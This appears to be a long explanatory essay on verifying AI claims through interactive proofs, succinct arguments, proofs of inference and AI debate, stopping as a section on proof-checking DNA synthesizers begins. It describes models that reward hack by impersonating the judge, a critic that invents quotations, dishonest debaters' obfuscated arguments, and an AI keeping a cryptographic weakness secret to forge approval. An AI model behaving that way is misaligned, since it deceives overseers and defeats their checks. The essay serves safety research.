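The suggester-verifier agent's test, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), has a form that suits sum-check. The difference between the two expected utilities is a sum over all possible circumstances, where each term is a probability times a difference in scores. If the world model expressed the probabilities and score differences as low-degree polynomials, the successor could state the total and prove it to the agent by sum-check. The agent would then only need to check that the total is not negative.

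The proposal assumes somebody has already found such a formula for "good", and finding one is at least as hard as writing any other specification. The successor's work also doubles with each unknown fact unless the problem has structure the successor can use.

### More than one prover

A checker can verify much harder claims if it questions two provers that cannot communicate with each other. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) compares this to questioning suspects who are trying to cover up a crime. The provers can agree on a story in advance, but neither knows what the checker has asked the other, so the checker can look for contradictions between their answers.

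Lund and colleagues report that Babai, Fortnow and Lund used this method to verify every claim in NEXP, the class in which each "yes" has evidence that may be exponentially long. The full result is MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for multi-prover interactive proofs. One claim in NEXP is "this safety statement has a proof in ZFC of at most 2^100 symbols". The checker could verify this without reading the proof, but the provers would have to find the proof and work through it, and no computer could store it. The method is more realistic for petabyte-sized proofs, which provers can produce. (Probabilistically checkable proofs and succinct arguments offer similar savings with one prover.)

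MIP* = RE (2020) shows that a weak checker can verify any claim in the class RE by questioning provers that share entangled quantum particles. RE contains every claim that a computer could confirm by searching for long enough, such as "this program eventually stops". There is no computable limit on how long the search might take, so the result does not show whether a real prover could finish it. Claims such as "this software never causes harm, however long it runs" are not in RE in general, so the result does not cover them.

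Both results still require a formal claim and a checker that keeps the provers apart during questioning. If the provers are two AI systems in the same data centre, the trusted base has to include whatever prevents them from exchanging messages.

### Models that prove their own answers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues have proposed training AI models to take the prover's role. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes how these self-proving models give an answer and then prove it correct to a checker. For example, a model could answer that the greatest common divisor of 42 and 30 is 6, and give the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 2 × 42. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers, and the equation shows that no larger number does.

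When an ordinary model is right 99% of the time, its user can't tell which answers are wrong. With a self-proving model, the checker rejects almost every wrong answer, whatever the model does. Training affects only how often the model proves a right answer, and that rate is guaranteed as an average over typical questions.

This works only for questions that already have a suitable proof system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people have to specify the checker by hand. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores training the checker too, which could extend the method to less formal tasks. But a trained checker may have weaknesses that a stronger prover can learn to exploit, and sum-check's soundness theorem does not apply to it.

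Many tasks also depend on human judgement, which has no formula to turn into a polynomial. Chen and colleagues treat a person or an outside database as an oracle, a source that answers questions by a process nobody can see. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof works for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being correct, the checker has to verify every answer. The usual response is debate, which adds a second AI to argue against the first.

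Chen and colleagues keep a single prover and identify two special cases where this works. In one, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and the checker needs to query it only once, at a random point. Unlike a person, a database can be extended to answer at such points.

In the other case, the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The prover runs the whole computation, commits to a list of all the questions and answers, and proves that they lead to the claimed result. (One version of this relies on cryptography.) The checker then checks a random sample of the answers against the oracle. If the result tolerates errors in 1% of the answers and more than 1% are false, a sample of 200 finds at least one false answer with a probability of about 87%. Repeating the check raises that probability.

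Safety judgements often lack this tolerance, because one dangerous item can make a whole plan unsafe. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but that doesn't help if every item has to be safe. With 1,000 items, the verdict on one item changes if about half of its answers change, which is one in 2,000 of all the answers, however many people the checker asks. The checker would then have to sample about 4,000 answers, whereas asking one person about each item would take only 1,000.

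Chen and colleagues have not yet tested their protocols in experiments. The protocols also require the checker to have a description of the computation the prover is supposed to carry out. The researchers leave open whether anything similar could work for tasks people do not know how to do.

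## Spot-checked and succinct proofs of AI computations

In the sum-check protocol, an honest prover has to add up a formula over every combination of circumstances. If the prover already has a written proof that is too long for the checker to read, it can instead, with less computation, rewrite the proof so that the checker only needs to read a few randomly chosen places.

One false line is enough to prove anything, and a checker that read random lines of the original proof would almost always miss a rare error, as Carlson's random tests of an AI's behaviour would. The rewritten proof therefore has to spread each error over most of its length.

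### The PCP theorem

PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proof. Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and four colleagues proved the PCP theorem in two papers in 1992. According to the theorem, every NP claim has a polynomial-time checker with these properties:

- If the claim is true, some proof of polynomial length makes the checker accept every time.
- If the claim is false, the checker rejects any purported proof with a probability of at least 1/2.
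- The checker reads only a constant number of bits of the proof, at random places. This number stays the same however long the proof is.

Johan Håstad showed in 1997 that a checker can catch a false claim about half the time by reading three bits of the proof, if it is allowed to reject a correct proof very occasionally.

"This safety claim has a formal proof of at most N symbols" is an NP claim whenever a checker could read N symbols, because the proof is the evidence. The theorem therefore applies to formal safety proofs. In the shortest known constructions, the rewritten proof is longer than the original by a factor of a fixed power of log N. Heule's petabyte-sized proof about colourings has about 2^54 bits, so log N is about 54, and a factor of log N cubed would make the proof about 157,000 times longer. Practical systems avoid most of this growth by having the prover send several shorter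 texts in turn, each after a new random challenge.

Repeating the test quickly makes an error unlikely. If each test misses a false claim half the time, 100 independent tests all miss it with a probability of about 10^−30. At three bits per test, they read 300 bits of the proof. (The checker still has to read the claim itself in full.)

These methods don't help anyone find a proof. The prover must first find the original proof and then process all of it, which takes longer than reading it. If the shortest proof that an action is safe has 2^100 lines, the prover can't produce it, so it has nothing to convert into a form that is quicker to check.

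### How one error spreads

The rewriting uses error-correcting codes, which engineers developed to protect messages from noise. A code turns each message into a longer text, so that any two different messages give texts that differ in many places. The Reed-Solomon code treats the message as a few values of a polynomial and then lists the polynomial's values at many more points.

Suppose a "proof" has just two entries, and the only rule is that each entry must be 0 or 1. The prover's entries are 0 and 1, and all calculations are modulo 101:

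1. The prover finds the straight line f through the two entries, with f(1) = 0 and f(2) = 1. This is f(x) = x − 1.
2. An entry v obeys the rule exactly when v(v − 1) = 0. So f(x)(f(x) − 1) has to be zero at x = 1 and at x = 2, which means that it equals (x − 1)(x − 2)Q(x) for some polynomial Q. Here Q(x) = 1.
3. The prover writes down the values of f and Q at all 101 points from 0 to 100.
4. The checker picks a random x, reads f(x) and Q(x), and tests whether f(x)(f(x) − 1) = (x − 1)(x − 2)Q(x).

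Suppose a dishonest prover uses the entries 0 and 2. The line becomes f(x) = 2x − 2, and the left side of the equation is (2x − 2)(2x − 3). At x = 2 this equals 2, while the right side is 0 whatever Q is, so the two sides are different polynomials. If Q is a constant, as it should be, both sides have degree at most 2, so they agree at no more than two of the 101 points. A single random test therefore catches the prover about 98% of the time, even though only one entry breaks the rule.

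The prover could try to get around this by choosing a new value of Q at each point to make the equation hold. So the checker must also test that the tables come from polynomials of low degree. In this example, any two values of Q must be equal and any three values of f must lie on a line. Longer proofs need more elaborate tests, but the checker still reads only a small part of each table.

The same method works for real proofs, which have rules connecting one line to another. For a proof with N entries, both sides of the equation have a degree below 2N, so a random check in a table of 100N points again catches an error about 98% of the time. Each table entry is a number with many digits, so cutting what the checker reads to a constant number of bits takes further layers of encoding.

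### Committing to a proof with a hash tree

The checker's questions are useful only if the prover fixes the text before seeing them. A prover that sees x before choosing f(x) and Q(x) can always make the equation hold. Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. With a good hash function, nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint.

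The prover cuts the rewritten proof into blocks and computes a fingerprint of each one. It then computes a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and repeats this until only one is left, the root. The prover sends the root to the checker, which then chooses which blocks to read. For each chosen block, the prover sends the block and the neighbouring fingerprints on the way up to the root. The checker recomputes the root from these and rejects the answer if the result differs from the root it received earlier.

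If encoding doubled the length of Heule's proof, it would fill about 2^47 blocks of 32 bytes. Opening one block takes 47 fingerprints, or 1.5 kilobytes, so opening 300 blocks takes less than half a megabyte. The prover still has to store or recompute more than four petabytes.

In 1994, Silvio Micali removed the need for the prover and checker to exchange messages. The prover instead derives the checker's random choices by hashing the root, so it cannot know them before it has fixed the text. Unlike the record of a sum-check conversation, the resulting proof convinces anyone who reads it later, and an operating system can store it. However, the prover can alter its text slightly and try again until it gets favorable choices. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of success, a fast computer will succeed almost at once, so designers must make that chance much smaller. In *FlashProve-Next*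 (Song 2026), the prover answers 153 random tests when the randomness comes from outside, but 315 when the prover derives it by hashing.

Computer scientists call the result a succinct argument. An argument gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, because a prover that can find two texts with the same fingerprint can cheat. The version without conversation is usually called a SNARK.

### Proving what a neural network computed

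The most developed use of succinct arguments in AI is to prove that a given network produced a given output. The company running the network first publishes a commitment to the network's weights. For each answer, it then proves that running those weights on the user's prompt gives that answer. Otherwise, a user could unknowingly receive answers from a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, adds that an outside evaluator has no other way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves.

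Until recently, generating these proofs was very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. For zkLLM, a specialised system from 2024, it gives 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, which assumes that each token takes the full 803 seconds. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) treats the 803 seconds as the time for a sequence of 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds per token.

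Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. One is FlashProve, which Anthropic built with outside researchers, and the other is Solberg's Sable. The figures for zkLLM in this table come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026):

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
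| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

Both new systems ran on a single graphics processor. FlashProve's time is an average over batches of requests, and its model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token of the answer, while Sable's covers the whole answer.

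Proving takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve's overhead was about 72 times ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Sable took 50 times as long as Solberg's own program for running the same model, and about 90 times as long as a faster ordinary program. At public prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents. Other systems remain slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a test of number formats, proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with fewer than a billion parameters, took 526 seconds on 32 processor threads.

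These proofs would save no time for a checker with the right hardware. Solberg's graphics processor runs the model on 4,096 tokens in 1.9 seconds, a tenth of the time one ordinary processor core takes to check the proof. But with the proof, the checker doesn't need the graphics processor or the weights. Solberg expects a better-written checking program to take a few seconds. Checking time also grows more slowly than the computation being proved. When the sequence was four times as long, the computation grew 5.4-fold, but checking took only about twice as long.

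### Correct execution and safety

A proof of inference shows that the network with the committed weights produced the output, but not that the output is true or that acting on it is safe. A dangerous plan written by a deceptive AI can still have a valid proof. Such a proof is still useful alongside a guarantee about the network's behaviour, because it shows that the network in use is the one that people analysed. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also suggests that these proofs could help verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

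The proof also concerns a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can change with the hardware and the order of operations, but proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B gave a different most likely next token from the original at 13.7% of positions, and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. A company would have to serve the whole-number version to prove its answers.

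Song avoids this change by checking only random samples of the original computation, with some allowance for rounding. The company commits to a record of the run, and each random test examines one block of it. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, measured by cost, then k tests catch it with a probability of

1 − (1 − σ)^k.

With σ = 0.5, ten tests catch more than 99.9% of attempts. But the scheme has no error-correcting code to spread a small error over the whole record, so if one block in a million is wrong, 315 tests find it about 0.03% of the time. Song's default settings accept a run even if nearly half of the computation, or nearly half of the generated tokens, breaks the rules. Lowering the allowed share to 10% takes 2,073 tests, and the proof then needs about 6.6 times the resources.

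These settings suit Song's purpose of catching companies that save money by running a cheaper model. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the answer by someone who has run the full computation. A designer who distrusts the prover's aims has to worry about such changes, because altering one word in a laboratory protocol can make it dangerous. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also opens only part of a committed run. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, 190 times faster than for zkLLM.

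### Proving that a long formal proof passed its checker

Succinct arguments work for any computation, including a run of a proof checker. An untrusted prover could run the proof checker on a long safety proof, then give the user a succinct argument that the proof checker accepted it. The user would verify only that argument. This comes closest to what a weak checker needs, because the formal proof establishes safety and the user doesn't have to read it.

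Researchers have built such systems for fairly small proofs. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh presented zkPi, which produces succinct arguments that a Lean proof exists. It handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib within 4.5 minutes each. The latest ordinary checker verifies all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so zkPi's overhead is far above Sable's 50-fold overhead. A 2022 system by Ning Luo and colleagues covers resolution proofs, including some about the correctness of Linux drivers. It is designed to keep the proof secret, and the checker's work still grows in proportion to the proof's length.

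Nobody has published a succinct argument for a proof as large as Heule's, but a rough estimate is possible. Heule's checker needed 15.6 CPU years. Checking Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would probably take between nine minutes and half an hour on eight threads. With 1,000 processors, proving that these checks succeeded would take:

| Formal proof | Overhead of 50 | Overhead of 10,000 |
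|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 4 to 12 minutes | 12 to 40 hours |
| Schur number five | 9 months | 156 years |

An overhead of 50 is optimistic, because neural networks repeat the same simple operations on large tables, whereas a proof checker jumps around in memory and does many different things. Even at 10,000, a proof with millions of lines seems feasible, while a record of a petabyte-sized search does not. (The estimate assumes that the work divides evenly among the processors.)

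Solberg is building something similar on a smaller scale. A 141-megabyte proof is too large to send with every answer, so Solberg plans a second proof showing that the checker accepts the first. Most of the checker's work is 4.2 million hash calculations. Proving these would take about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the time the main proof takes. The parts that would prove the checker's other arithmetic do not exist yet.

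A succinct argument is most useful when many devices need to check the same long proof, or when a device has too little memory for it. Buzzard needed a machine with 500 gigabytes to compile the Fermat proof, while an ordinary phone could hold an 18.8-megabyte file. But if the proof checker has a bug like the one in Lean's kernel in July 2026, a false proof can pass it, and the succinct argument will correctly show that it passed. Running a second proof checker still requires the long proof.

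The program that verifies the argument is also part of the trusted base. *ArkLib*, a Lean project to formally verify succinct arguments, warns that they are difficult to implement correctly and that a soundness bug lets an attacker forge proofs. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that their protocol is sound and wrote a slow Lean checker that accepts only what the theorem covers. It agreed with their fast checker on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, they do not promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

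### Cryptography that a stronger prover might break

Succinct arguments are sound only if the prover cannot break the cryptography they rely on. People judge that cryptography to be safe mostly because others have tried to break it and failed, but a powerful AI that is better at mathematics may succeed.

This has already happened with some widely used cryptography. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, but human cryptographers had not reported them. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public.

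The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. The best public clue comes from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two older families of cryptographic methods. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which NIST, the American standards agency, chose to withstand quantum computers.

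Prince's advice, if right, divides the existing systems into two groups. zkLLM commits to its data with elliptic curves, as does *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a network layer by layer, using under 4 kilobytes per part. A prover that could break these curves could change the committed data after seeing the checker's questions, and so prove false claims. FlashProve and Sable use hash functions instead. One of NIST's post-quantum standards also relies only on hash functions, which is mildly reassuring, although it uses different ones. The hash-based systems seem safer, but their proofs are larger, at 18.8 and 141 megabytes, compared with 0.18 megabytes for zkLLM.

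Nobody has proved that any hash function is secure. If P equals NP, efficient methods for finding two texts with the same fingerprint exist for all of them. Micali's method also has a gap, because its security proof treats the hash function as a source of perfectly random answers, which no real function is. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this gap to prove false claims in a standard sum-check-based system without breaking the hash function. They needed to choose the program whose output they were proving, and they designed it to calculate the same hash as the checker. Designers can block this attack, and they should also choose the program themselves instead of accepting one from the prover.

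A successful forgery would look exactly like a valid proof. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the weaknesses they found, but an AI that found one could keep it secret until it wanted a dangerous action approved. Replacing the cryptography afterwards would protect later decisions but could not undo an action the checker had already allowed.

Interactive proofs such as sum-check avoid this risk because they need no cryptography, but they cannot be as short in general. Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad showed in 1998 that if the two sides exchange only b bits in total, a randomised computer can decide the claim by itself in time roughly exponential in b. So if a very short exchange could prove, without cryptography, that some long formal proof exists, a computer could quickly tell whether such proofs exist, which researchers do not expect to be possible.

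The PCP theorem needs no cryptography. The hash tree only stops the prover from changing the proof. Without a hash tree, the prover could write the encoded proof to storage that it cannot alter once written, and the checker could read random places from it directly. The checker would then need access to the whole encoded proof, which is practical for gigabytes but expensive for petabytes. The trusted base would include the storage and the source of random numbers instead of the hash function.

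## Debate between AI systems when the argument is too long to read

Sum-check, PCPs and succinct arguments generally can't verify claims that depend on human judgement, such as whether a contract is fair or a research plan is careless. Debate avoids this limitation by adding a second AI.

One AI makes a claim, the other disputes it, and a human judge examines only the step of the argument on which they finally disagree. Each step must be one the judge would accept after looking at it carefully, but it doesn't have to follow from axioms.

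*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. In its example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One AI answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows only this line of argument and ignores everything else about the two places. An AI that changes its answer loses. The rewards are zero-sum, and developers use them to train both AIs. After training, an AI can answer questions without a debate.

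In theory, a judge with limited time can decide far more questions through debate than alone. A judge that can run any polynomial-time computation can answer questions in P by itself. If an AI supplies evidence, the judge can also confirm claims in NP. If a second AI may reply to that evidence, the judge can decide claims of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, this test succeeds". Each further reply adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that a polynomial number of replies is enough for every question in PSPACE, provided that both debaters play perfectly. Sum-check reaches the same class with one prover, but the judge's test must be written as a polynomial. Chen and colleagues note that the debate result still holds when the test is a black box, such as a person's opinion.

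Suppose an AI claims to know how many primes there are below 2^100. It states the total and how many are in the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent picks a half with a false count. The AI then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

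### One wrong step in a million

Suppose a prover defends a plan with an argument of a million steps, one of which is wrong. At a minute per step, a judge would need more than eight working years to read it all. If the judge checks 100 random steps instead, the chance of finding the error is 1 in 10,000.

With an opponent, the judge can halve the disputed part of a million-step argument in each round. The prover first states what it has established by step 500,000. If the error comes earlier, the opponent disputes this statement. Otherwise, it accepts the statement and disputes the second half. The prover then states what it has established by the middle of the disputed half, and so on. After about 20 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

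If the prover writes out every step in advance, the opponent can name the wrong one immediately. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the judge then has to read. For a computation of a million simple logic operations, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed operation, one for its result and two for its inputs.

This relies on the opponent knowing where the error is. An opponent that picks a half at random each time reaches the wrong step about once in a million debates, a hundred times less often than the judge's random sample does. If the argument is the record of a computer simulation, the opponent can rerun the simulation and compare results. In general, Irving and colleagues have to assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this is true.

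### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous. The researchers fixed this with stricter rules, such as requiring each side to list definite claims and then continuing the debate on one of them.

Barnes and Christiano could not prevent another tactic, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the flaw. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could construct such arguments for every physics question in the study.

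They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that this number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and claim that no prime factor is below X and that none is above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split whichever claim they debate next in the same way. When the debaters reach a single candidate, it almost certainly isn't a factor, so the dishonest debater's last claim is true and the judge sees nothing wrong.

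A judge could probably learn to distrust this trick, because the honest side can explain that factoring is hard. The physics arguments had no similar weakness for the honest side to point out. To build one, a debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer they have to defend were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and supports the answer, then repeat this with many other claims. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten such claims is false. The debater doesn't know which, so questioning the debater doesn't help.

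Honest arguments looked much like dishonest ones to the judge, because they were also long and one mistake could ruin them. Two honest arguments had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small final claim, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can only establish what they could have checked themselves. In complexity theory, this reduces debate from PSPACE to MA, which is NP with a checker that may use random numbers. A judge can trust an argument if it is short enough for the debaters to search completely, or if it would take many errors to make it fail. They believe that many important decisions have no argument like this. An AI may know from experience that a plan is dangerous,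 much as an expert does, and still be unable to find the flaw in a million-step argument that the plan is safe.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One approach is to have the prover write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent reads it and names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that if the argument has T steps, an honest debater on either side needs work of order T log T, and the number of human judgements is constant regardless of T. They also prove that an honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

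Obfuscation fails here because any flaw is in a written step, where an honest opponent can find it by reading. A prover defending the claim that RSA-2048 is prime would have to write out more than 10^308 divisions to rule out factors one by one.

People don't always agree, so the paper also treats each human judgement as a probability. Suppose an AI, acting as the prover, reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out studies with clear flaws. It states a 75% probability that a person would see a clear flaw in one study. If the opponent disputes that figure, developers ask human raters about the study, and the prover wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

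Small errors in these probabilities can add up. The theorem therefore assumes that if every probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than K × δ, for some number K. The number of human judgements then grows as K². If K is small, the length of the argument doesn't matter. But if the conclusion depends on every one of a million steps being right, K can be close to a million, and K² is about a trillion. For an argument of this length, the method saves human effort only if K is well below 1,000.

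A "constant" number of judgements can still be large. With K = 1, the paper's protocol requires roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Its constants come from a worst-case proof, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer judgements.

The theorem assumes that the prover can write out an argument that people could check, and that both debaters can predict very accurately how people would judge each step. This seems plausible for some claims about an action's effects, such as whether a reaction will stay below a certain pressure, since engineers can write out such calculations. It is much less plausible for the long-term effects of a new chemical or law. An AI might base its forecast on patterns in millions of examples, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument for the forecast that people could judge may be far too long to produce, even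 when the AI's own reasoning is short. The theorem also takes human judgement as the standard of truth, so the debate cannot correct a mistake that people consistently make.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims into parts, so that nobody has to write out the whole argument. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true:

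1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In each round, the prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it is wrong. The number of points depends on the size of the error. There is no human judgement until the last round, so before then the estimator's probability for a claim is checked against its later probabilities for the parts of that claim.

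Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and says this estimate is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 because the subclaim is true, and a 10% chance of losing 0.9 because it is false. On average the prover gains nothing, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

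Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but only by a limited factor, which includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. When q = 10, that term is about a billion, so each split must have only a few subclaims. The proof uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one.

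### Stability

The estimator could also reject an honest prover's true claim by giving each part of it a slightly low probability, so that no single estimate is far wrong. To prevent this, the theorem requires the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number that is smaller for more stable arguments.

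Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. If there are 12 studies, eight support the drug, and at least two of those eight must be wrong for the majority to disappear. The average number of wrong ones is at most 8ε, so the chance of two or more is at most 4ε, and ρ is 4. Other arguments can be much less stable, or more so:

| The conclusion holds if | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
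|---|---|---|
| All 12 steps are right | 1 of 12 | 12 |
| Most of 12 studies support it, and 8 do | 2 of 8 | 4 |
| At least 3 of 6 safety barriers work, and all 6 do | 4 of 6 | 1.5 |

Stability affects how many debates training needs. If a debate has d rounds, it takes on the order of ρ^d debates before the rewards begin to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones. Splitting a claim into 12 parts in each of five rounds produces 12^5, or about 249,000, simple claims. A debate that visited them all would need a human judgement on each, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out for arguments of this kind. Training needs on the order of 1,000 debates if ρ = 4, but about 249,000 if ρ = 12, which is no saving over judging every claim. The method therefore doesn't help with a million-step argument in which every step matters.

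If no stable argument exists, the prover can't earn the reward for a true claim, but a false claim doesn't become easier to defend. That is the right way round for safety. (A version from July 2026 corrects the definition of stability, because the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error.)

A claim that an action is harmless tends to be unstable, because one overlooked route to harm is enough to make it false. Engineers can make it more stable by adding independent barriers, as in the last row of the table. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that debaters supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, which depend on every step, and use prover-estimator debate for subclaims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence.

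The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly, which rules out arguments that an AI can't break into parts it understands. The guarantee is an average over questions, so an AI that lies about one action in a million loses almost nothing. This limit matters less when the danger comes from many small lies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), for example, considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by producing false results.

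### Weak judges and strong debaters

Experiments with language models use much shorter arguments and mostly test whether an opponent helps a weaker judge at all. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model solved a programming or logic puzzle and defended its answer. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right, sometimes after also reading a critique by a second copy of the strong model. The score averages how well the judge recognised right answers and wrong ones:

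| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 or +7.3 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

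The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Training makes the judge's task harder, because the debaters learn what it will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its answers impersonated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy fell after reaching 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave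 an accuracy of 77.3%.

The critic also learned to mislead. In early tests it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution, which easily swayed the judge. Giving the solver a second turn to answer the critique compensated for much of the judge's weakness.

Debate also helps human judges, but not by much. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology. The judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve.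 Random guessing would score 50%, so 57.6% may be useful as a training signal over thousands of debates, but it is far too low for approving a single dangerous action. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be chance.

Persuasive style also affects people's verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic, while the facts of the story stayed the same. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one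 AI judge, so a random sample might have had less effect. An AI that trains against human judges would also select for tactics that work, because it would keep whatever wins.

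## A DNA synthesizer that demands a proof of safety

Unlike the judge of a debate, a proof checker can't be swayed by jargon or length. Tegmark and Omohundro want to put a proof checker inside every dangerous machine. Critics have argued most about the example of the DNA synthesizer, which builds DNA molecules from a sequence of letters sent by a customer. Under the proposal, the synthesizer would stay idle until it received a proof that the job was safe.

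Tegmark and Omohundro consider a scenario in which terrorists use an AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA, and spread it from drones. The design software, the chips that run it, the synthesizer and the drones would each work only if given a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to get past all of them.

### Provable contracts

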